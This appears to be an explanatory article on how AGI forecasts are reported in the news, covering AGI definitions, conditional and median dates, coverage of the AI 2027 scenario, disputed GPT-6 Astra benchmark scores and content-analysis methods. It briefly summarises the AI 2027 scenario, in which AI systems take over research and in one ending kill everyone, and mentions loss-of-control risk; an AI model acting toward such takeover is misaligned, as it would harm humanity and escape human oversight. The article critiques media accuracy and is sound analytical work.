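# Journalism and the public understanding of AGI: how forecasts are reported, how reporters are trained, and what coverage has achieved

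## AGI forecasts and the route by which they reach the public

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Companies, researchers and professional forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive and what it will do. Most people see these estimates in a news article, a broadcast or an online post, after someone has chosen one number from many and left out most of the conditions attached to it.

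AGI was a specialist subject until November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Worldwide searches for "ChatGPT" soon overtook searches for "artificial intelligence", according to the University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC*, and by December 2025 96% of American adults had heard of AI. Two public appeals in 2023 brought the technology's more extreme prospects into general news. In March, signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics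 and nuclear war. (Writers on the subject use "existential risk" for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.) Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, judge the May statement the most successful attempt so far to win public and media attention for AI's dangers. By 2026, calls to slow down were coming from within the AI industry.

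### What counts as AGI

Forecasters need a definition of AGI precise enough for people to agree on whether it has arrived, and they use different ones. The most detailed is in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. An older definition, of what is called "high-level machine intelligence", comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which they surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and see the pooled result, has two AGI questions, each with a list of tests that a single system must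 pass.

| Definition | What the AI must do | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks | Is commercially available; costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour; more than half the panel agrees that it exists |
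| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | Feasibility counts, adoption does not; science continues without major disruption |
| "Weakly general" AI (Metaculus) | Pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from person; resolve ambiguous sentences; reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam; learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge | One unified system does all four |
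| First "general" AI (Metaculus) | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, text, images and audio; assemble a complicated model car from instructions; score highly on question sets from many academic fields and on programming problems | One unified system does all four |

These definitions describe different events. An AI that could do all desk work but could not assemble a model car would meet the first definition and fail the last. A system might pass the four "weakly general" tests and still be of little use to an accountant. The wording can vary even within one organisation. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's own article sets the bar at the 90th percentile, while a footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and a reporter in a hurry could copy either.

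The AI Impacts survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The questions look nearly equivalent, but the combined forecast gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. A gap of more than sixty years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, and the researchers do not know why. The wording alone may explain it, but the occupation question also followed a series of questions about particular jobs and lacked the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed.

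### What the date in a forecast means

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It should be given as the probability of arrival by each of several dates, such as 2030 and 2040. The public usually hears only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A forecaster whose median is 2047 thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive after 2047 or never.

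A group forecast also requires combining individual answers, and methods differ. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median of its panellists' answers. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's pairs, and averaged the curves. If F_i(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to arrival by year t, the group's forecast is F(t) = (1/n) Σ F_i(t), and the group's median is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. For high-level machine intelligence, with 1,714 respondents, that year was 2047. The same curve reached 10% by 2027, so the 2023 respondents took early arrival seriously even though their median was 24 years away.

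Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The date by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving was 34 years away in the first group's forecasts and 17 years away in the second group's.

A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition is met. The Forecasting Research Institute put its question in two parts: how likely is it that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and if that happens, in which year? The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Drop the condition and the meaning changes, because an even chance within an 80% chance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. On those answers the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and the date at which it becomes more likely than not lies later. (The product is approximate, since each figure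 is the middle of many people's answers.)

Forecasts can also estimate what would follow if a condition were met. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The two organisations gave them hypothetical test results and asked how much AI progress would then accelerate and what would follow for society. Respondents did not have to believe that the results would ever occur, so a story that reported their answers as unconditional predictions would misstate them.

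That pilot belongs to a second kind of claim, about impact. "AGI by 2040" is a claim about timing, and it leaves open whether the following years bring prosperity, mass unemployment, disaster or little change. Grace and colleagues asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence existed. Their median respondent gave a 20% chance that worldwide technological progress would have sped up dramatically two years later, and an 80% chance after thirty years. The Forecasting Research Institute measures impact on a scale from the statistician Nate Silver, who ranks technologies roughly as seismologists rank earthquakes: credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Its experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. These questions do not mention AGI, so someone could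 expect AGI late and a huge effect early, or the reverse.

### Who makes the claims

Heads of AI companies are the most prominent forecasters. They are worth listening to because they see unreleased systems before anyone else does. But they also raise money, recruit staff and lobby governments based on what those systems may become. Warnings can help them do this nearly as much as boasts, since both imply that the product is powerful. Their public statements also differ widely from what other informed people expect. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first full account of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), though this comparison doesn't show who is right.

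Surveys of academic and industrial AI researchers are large, and their respondents know the technology. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, the respondents are experts "in AI research, not AI forecasting". They may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the economic and political factors that affect the pace of AI progress. Researchers also have a stake, since predicting that AI will be very important helps to bring in grants and students, though it is hard to say how much this influences anonymous answers.

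Forecasting panels depend on accuracy for their standing, but nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until 2050, so their incentive to be accurate is weakest on the question that interests the public most. Short-range questions provide some check on their accuracy. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task, measured in human working time, the best AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. With more than seven months of the year left, the panel's forecast looked too low, at least on that measure. Some smaller groups forecast milestones other than AGI. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a forecasting model first built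 to predict an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Reporters could easily present the date for this milestone as a date for AGI, which is a different milestone.

Campaign groups publish forecasts and surveys to change policy, usually openly. The Future of Life Institute has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from what it calls extreme large-scale risks. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents a poll of 2,000 American adults as a clear mandate for strong independent oversight. The sample was respectable, but the wording needs scrutiny. Before answering questions about superhuman AI, respondents read that many AI researchers believe the step up from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks, and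 that supporters expect enormous benefits. A reporter who quotes only the percentages leaves out what respondents read before answering.

The original documents are demanding to read. The AI Impacts paper runs to 48 journal pages, and Murphy and colleagues drew on 1.7 million words of panellists' written reasons. A reporter covering such a document decides which definition to mention, whether to include the forecast's condition, and whether to begin with the company head or the panel, and most readers never see the alternatives.

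### Where people hear about AI

Pollsters seldom ask where people learn about AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's report on its poll for the Future of Life Institute, found that the leading sources among American adults in autumn 2025 were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. People who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do relied most on science communicators and traditional news, while those with middling or low scores relied on social media and traditional news. For guidance on AI safety, respondents favoured university researchers and international bodies. Independent technology journalists were also among the trusted sources, and one in five respondents trusted nobody.

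Pew Research Center's *Americans’ main sources of information on various topics are diverse* (2026) is a newer survey, with March 2026 figures on where adults get information about eleven public issues. AI is not among them, and the closest issue is federal regulation of technology and media companies. On that topic, 44% of adults named the news media as their main source, 19% social media, 10% government sources and 4% friends, family or acquaintances. Another 17% got no information about it. The social media and no-information shares were both the highest for any of the eleven issues.

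Other evidence comes from polls about news in general. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults. About three-quarters got news at least sometimes from news websites or apps, and similar shares did so from search engines and from social media. Social media had the most frequent users, with 41% of adults, and 56% of those under 30, often getting news there. Only 11% often got news from podcasts. There is less evidence on video, but the Reuters Institute's *How 2025 shaped journalism* (2025) counts the United States among the countries where "news creators", individuals who publish news and commentary on online platforms, have a very significant impact. Established outlets keep an advantage in breaking news. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* cites a Pew finding from December 2025 that 36% of American adults turn first to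 a news organisation they prefer.

Polls from 2026 give little support to the University of South Carolina researchers' description of AI assistants as a major gateway to news and information. In May, 7% of American adults told Gallup that they relied on AI tools a great deal or a fair amount for news, and 57% did not use them for news at all, according to Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). In the Verasight poll, 61% never got news from a chatbot. These polls probably miss some exposure, because people also come across AI-written text without choosing to. The Reuters Institute found that 54% of people across six countries in 2025 had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, and only a third of those people said they always or often clicked through to the links. Someone who searches for "when will AGI arrive" may therefore get an AI-generated summary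 of news stories that summarise a forecast.

None of these surveys traced a claim about AGI from its source to a reader. Academics have hardly begun to study this. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found AGI "almost absent" from the empirical ones.

### How coverage can act on readers

In research on the influence of news, framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out, which may change how readers judge it. A reporter can present the same new AI model as a threat to office jobs or as a step towards human extinction and get every fact right in both versions. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk had the least. The researchers openly want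 to mobilise the public, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

Agenda setting is the effect of news coverage on which subjects people think are important, rather than on what they think about them. A possible case occurred in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, including that of a young man named Adam Raine. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, and rose only with these stories. The timing fits agenda setting, but searches are evidence of curiosity, and a survey would be needed to find out what people consider important.

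Such a survey measures salience, which is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet in various polls around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. People can worry about something and still give it little thought when they vote. Where salience is low, officials and organised interests have more room to settle policy among themselves.

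## How a forecast becomes a headline

A forecaster usually writes a long report and then a short summary or press release. A reporter works from the summary, sometimes before the full report is public, and an editor adds a headline of about a dozen words. Other outlets then rewrite the story. The resulting stories can leave out the definition of AGI, the condition attached to the date, the range of probabilities around it, the forecaster's own stake in the forecast, and any later revision.

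A forecast can lose nuance in the forecasters' own summary, before any reporter covers it. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a blog post summarising superforecasters' predictions of when AI would beat them at forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objected to the word "bullish" and argued that the post left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it had its own reasons to object. Still, a busy reporter is far more likely to read the post than the report.

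### Turning a panel's answers into one year

The institute's June 2026 article on AGI has the same weakness. One of its subheadings gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, and only the text underneath explains that this date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. A reporter who copies the subheading will write that experts expect AGI by 2050, although their answers put the chance at only about 40%.

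That 40% is the 80% chance the median expert gave AGI of arriving before 2100, multiplied by the 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100 at all. The same multiplication can be used to find the unconditional median, the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The conditional probability for that year must be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those two points reaches 62.5% in the middle of 2057.

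| Year | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Probability without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Removing the condition therefore moves the median by seven or eight years. It also restores the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, which a headline that gives only a single year leaves out.

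The 80% and the 2050 may come from different people, so how rough these figures are depends on who gave which answers. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 at all, at 90%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real survey, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives about 86%, 16% and 20%, with a median of 20%. If the same three people had instead answered 50%, 90% and 20% to the second question, the median of their products would be about 48%. Finding the real panel's median would require the individual answers. A news story can fairly report "roughly 40%", but "40.0%" would be too precise.

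The range matters as much as the midpoint. Even if the condition is met, the middle half of the experts' distribution spans 26 years, from 2039 to 2065. Across all the questions in the panel's first rounds, Murphy and colleagues traced about half of the total variation in expert forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between people. A story that quotes two confident people with opposite views shows the disagreement but not how unsure most individual experts are.

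The event being forecast is also easy to misdescribe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could happen before or after AGI arrives. Comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, show that it revised its first report after readers pointed out a related error in how it handled a question asking forecasters to predict the panel's own later view. Since the institute made this error with its own question, a reporter with an hour to file will probably make a similar one.

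None of this requires a long headline. "Experts see 40% chance of AGI by 2050" is as short as the misleading version.

### AI 2027 and its "delay"

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In the story, AI systems take over computer programming in early 2027 and then AI research, and within about a year they are better than the best humans at everything. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone by the middle of 2030.

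When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The year in the title was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. His median had been 2027 when the writing began but had since moved. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on Astral Codex Ten, answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought things would move so fast. It explained that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would be annoying. Lifland defended the scenario more fully in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI research, arguing that a vague forecast is more likely to come true but a detailed one is worth having even when it is unlikely to.

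The mode and the median of a forecast are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a forecaster in early 2025 gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 15% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 15% in 2028, and spreads the other 45% over later years and never. The mode is 2027. The median is 2028, because the running total is 40% at the end of 2027 and 55% at the end of 2028. Although 2027 is the forecaster's "most likely year", the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year.

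Six weeks after publication, the New York Times ran an interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". A copy circulates as Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Near the start, Kokotajlo interrupts to say that the future is very hard to predict, that this is one scenario among many, and that his current guess is "more like 2028 instead of 2027". Douthat jokes about the extra year of civilisation. He also disputes the speed of the forecast, betting that it would take five to ten years to get from the design of a robot plumber to factories full of them. Readers who saw only the headline got the 2027 date without learning that it was uncertain and contested.

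That mattered in January 2026, when the team's new forecasting model produced later dates and newspapers reported a postponement. The Irish Examiner also ran the Guardian's story, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The text is better than the headline. It notes that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It then reports that the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and had set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence. It adds that the new forecast does not estimate when AI might destroy humanity, although the headline announces a delay to that event.

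Other outlets went further, reporting a statistical revision about software as news about the apocalypse. Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline", although no version of the scenario ends humanity in 2027. The Daily Mirror promised that an expert would reveal "exactly how long is left". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) presented the change as a doomsayer rethinking the date of humanity's end.

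Later that month the authors replied in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They sorted the mistakes into three groups and named the outlets:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Mirror had implied that the team was confident of a milestone in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror had compared the old *mode* with a new figure of another kind, the date the model gives when every input is set to its median.
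- The same four had presented the date displayed on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, when the site was using Lifland's inputs.

The combined effect can be large. Comparing the year in the title of AI 2027 with Lifland's January 2026 median of 2035 makes AGI seem to have slipped by eight years. One of those years is the gap between Kokotajlo's original mode and median, and three more are the gap between his original median and Lifland's. Only the remaining four years or so reflect a change in Lifland's forecast. Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035.

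The authors are judging coverage of their own work, and they concede that some of the fault was theirs. They had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently, and after the articles appeared they changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's. Visitors to the website could also mistake a model's output for the forecaster's own view. Lifland placed AGI a year and a half earlier than his model did, because he thought the model left out some ways in which progress could speed up. The press made real errors, but the group made them likely by putting a year in its title, since people would naturally remember it.

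The AI Futures Project continued to revise its timelines in 2026. The subtitle of its April update reminded readers that it had promised to revise "in both directions", and in the summer the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter. Between the two updates, the group published *AI 2040*, an essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026). The year in the title is a policy goal, as the group wants governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040. Readers who take both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* as forecasts could wrongly conclude that the group had pushed its prediction back by thirteen years.

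### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Claims that AGI has already arrived go through the same process, with test scores in place of dates. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing that day with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios used the phrase in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), and so did VentureBeat, in *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026). Both stories appeared within twenty seconds of 2 p.m. New York time, when OpenAI had planned to publish its own announcement. The reporters had written them in advance from the briefing and from material that readers could not yet check.

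Brockman's longer statement was more cautious. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he said that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and "it might be about this model". Fried reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Franzen turned Brockman's guess about how people would later date AGI into a company position, writing that OpenAI considered the model the likely onset of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out that the launch materials contain no formal claim of that sort.

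The claim came to rest on a score from ARC-AGI-3, a test built by the ARC Prize Foundation. The test puts an AI into simple turn-based games without instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on launch day, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

The runs used different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it can use and what information it retains. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they fit. The choice of harness mattered more than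 the reasoning setting. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

Which score is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argues that its own set-up is closer to how people actually use the model. It had been making this argument since July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument is reasonable, because a person who had to start each move from written notes would play worse too. A reporter could defend using either score if the story explained which one it was.

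The comparison that spread is harder to defend. A table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Only a footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained three days later that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. In that harness Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's score, but the mixed comparison makes the ratio nearly thirteen. If OpenAI's settings tripled Sol's score on these games, as they did in OpenAI's July experiment, the Sol score comparable to Astra's 99.9% would be around 23%.

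Sceptical coverage needs checking against the original as much as excited coverage does. TNW admitted that its own launch story had carried the mixed comparison without a caveat, and it deserves credit because such open corrections are rare. But the correction went too far in saying that OpenAI had declared the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9% score. Brockman's remarks, as reporters quoted them, do not cite the test, and Fried's story never mentions it. Live Science overcorrected too. It attributed to critics the view that the scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization", though ARC Prize describes retained reasoning and condensed history. It also called the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW described its features as documented and open to any developer.

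No score on this test could have proved or disproved Brockman's claim, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and playing the test's games is not work. ARC Prize had also warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games, unlike the world, are closed and follow fixed rules. It repeated on launch day that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

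Some reporters got all this right on deadline. The headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gave both results and the reason for the gap on the first day. Business Standard told its readers that the 99.9% figure needs a caveat whenever anyone quotes it. In Japan, ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* followed a more common pattern. Its headline says Astra surpasses humans in the "power to take on the unknown", but its third paragraph gives the 62.7% score and states that AGI has not arrived.

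OpenAI also changed its numbers while people were quoting them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement for Fortune. The draft that OpenAI sent to reporters under embargo gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which is the adapter result at maximum effort in ARC Prize's table. The later figure of 99.9% is the result one or two effort settings lower, so the change looks like a switch to the best of several runs. OpenAI does state in its post that it reports the maximum score at any effort setting. Other figures changed more than once. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test was listed as 4.2% in the afternoon, 2% by early evening and 4.2% again the next day. The score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a set of very hard mathematics problems fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%.

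OpenAI attributed the changes to ordinary noise and to fixes intended to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies explain each revision. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical and pointed to the marketing value of re-running a test until the result improves. Forlini also mentions that OpenAI may go public in 2027. None of this proves bad faith, and some revisions favoured Anthropic, but OpenAI had a lot at stake and was choosing which run to publish. Reporters working from the embargoed draft had no way to show this.

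### A warning about entry-level jobs

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Axios titled its story "A white-collar bloodbath". The title conveys the alarm but omits the details a reader would need to check the claim, including the word "could", the restriction to entry-level jobs, and the dates.

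The warning combines a prediction about entry-level office jobs with one about overall unemployment, and the two need different evidence. Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear while overall unemployment stayed well below 10%, because those jobs are a limited share of all jobs and some of the people who lost them would find other work. A reporter who checks the warning against the national unemployment rate is therefore testing only the second prediction. To test the first, a reporter can compare young workers in occupations whose work AI can do with those in occupations whose work it cannot, although higher interest rates or a hiring slump in one industry could produce a similar gap between the two groups.

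The forecast is also hard to check because its window of one to five years runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and by autumn 2026 only the first few months have passed. It is too early to tell from employment figures whether Amodei was right, and a weak year for graduates would not change that. Even the figures for 2030 may not settle the question, because "could" does not specify a probability. Attaching a percentage to each part would have made the forecast better and given reporters a better story.

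### "Sooner" and "later" from the same evidence

The main AGI forecasts disagree partly about the date, but they also differ in what they describe and when people made them. These other differences are easy to miss when the forecasts are put side by side.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 without the condition |
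| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | The same for every occupation | 2116 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | January 2026 | AGI | January 2035 |

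Metaculus also publishes two running forecasts of when AGI will arrive, each with its own list of tests. A reporter who wants an early date can quote the forecast with the easier list.

A reporter in spring 2026 who wanted to know whether experts think AGI is getting closer could have found support for opposite headlines. "Experts push back AGI" could rest on the panel's date of 2050, which is three years later than the 2047 of the AI Impacts survey. But the two surveys asked different people about different events, and only one attached the pre-2100 condition. The same June article from the Forecasting Research Institute also supports "experts raise their expectations of AI". Panellists had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 the previous summer, and when they rated it again, their average rose by 0.20 of a level among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters on the ten-level scale. The second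 headline would be accurate but would make the change look larger than it was, since 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The institute titled the article *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but the question it had repeated was about impact. The article contains no earlier AGI date from the panel, so it cannot show whether that date moved.

A single forecaster can supply both headlines. The AI Futures Project has published its two authors' median dates for AGI going back years:

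| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest estimate | About 2070 (in 2018) | 2060 (in 2021) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In January 2026 a reporter could truthfully have written that Lifland expected AGI about four years later than he had the previous spring, or that he expected it three years sooner than he had two years before. Newspapers reported the delay that month because the natural comparison was with *AI 2027*, which people had heard of. Over the whole record, both men's forecasts have moved decades closer to the present, and the postponement of 2025 is a small reversal at the end. A story has to name the starting point to be fair about the direction of change.

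### Questions to put to a forecast

The failures above suggest a short list of questions. A reporter can put most of them to the forecaster in one email.

1. What exactly has to happen, and who decides that it has? Newspapers reported a delay to human extinction when the forecast concerned autonomous coding and superintelligence.
2. Does the date depend on a condition, and what is the probability without it? The panel's 2050 becomes about 2057.
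3. Is the year a median, a most likely year or the output of a model? Setting the most likely year in the title of *AI 2027* beside a later median added a false year to its "delay".
4. How wide is the range? Half of the panel's conditional probability lies outside the years from 2039 to 2065.
5. Whose view is it? A website's default setting turned Lifland's inputs into Kokotajlo's opinion, and a briefing turned Brockman's opinion into OpenAI's.
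6. Were both sides of the comparison measured in the same way? Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% were not.
7. What does the forecaster gain if people believe it? OpenAI was selling the model whose score it chose, and the AI Futures Project wants governments to slow AI down.
8. What was the previous forecast, and has the document changed since publication? Save a dated copy, because OpenAI's figures changed within an afternoon.
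9. By when could the forecast turn out wrong, and what evidence would show it? Amodei's "could" leaves this open until 2030 and possibly beyond.

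## What the news says about advanced AI

A single misleading headline is weak evidence of what newspapers usually print, so researchers measure coverage through content analysis. They collect a sample of news items, classify each by topic, source or tone according to written rules, and count the results. There are fairly few such studies, and most are about AI in general. In a review of attitude research by Biały and colleagues, only 3.2% of the works, or about eight, analysed news media, though such a review would miss some studies of news alone.

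### How a content analysis works

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied which dangers of AI the English-language press reports around the world. They searched an online news database for 41 keywords and found 1.2 million articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Keeping only national news outlets with a rated political leaning left 163,314 articles. Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links blocked about three-quarters of those, leaving a final sample of 42,853 articles from 27 countries. The sample therefore probably under-represents newspapers that charge for access.

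For their coding scheme, a list of categories with definitions, the researchers started from a published list of risks based on 8 government and 16 company policies. They added a category whenever a reported harm didn't fit an existing one. The published list had no entry for "existential risks", so they added one and defined it broadly to include extinction, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that works against human interests.

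Two people applying the scheme separately should reach the same answers, but raw agreement is a poor test of this when a topic is rare. If two coders each tag 3% of articles at random as being about extinction, they will still agree on about 94% of articles, nearly always because neither used the tag. Researchers therefore use measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 harms by hand and reached 0.97.

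They then had OpenAI's model GPT-4o list the harms in every article and classify all 47,731 of them. They checked its labels against their own for the 1,060 harms. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged only 0.60 across categories. The researchers kept the six categories with recall of at least 0.70, including existential risk, although precision in some categories with high recall was only in the low to mid 0.60s.

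Such errors partly cancel out in totals, because wrong labels offset missed cases. If a category has 65% precision and 70% recall, then 650 of every 1,000 labels are correct, and the true number of cases is 650 ÷ 0.70, or about 930. The total is close even though about a third of the labels are wrong. Comparisons between groups of outlets are less reliable, because the model may make more mistakes on one group's articles than on another's.

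The last choice is the denominator. Allaham and colleagues report existential risks in 7.24% of articles, meaning articles that mention at least one harm. That is about 1,181 articles, and the same 1,181 can look prominent or rare:

| Denominator | Articles | Share with existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Articles reporting a harm from AI | 16,312 | 7.2% |
| Articles reporting any effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 | 3.6% |
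| All AI articles in the sample | 42,853 | 2.8% |

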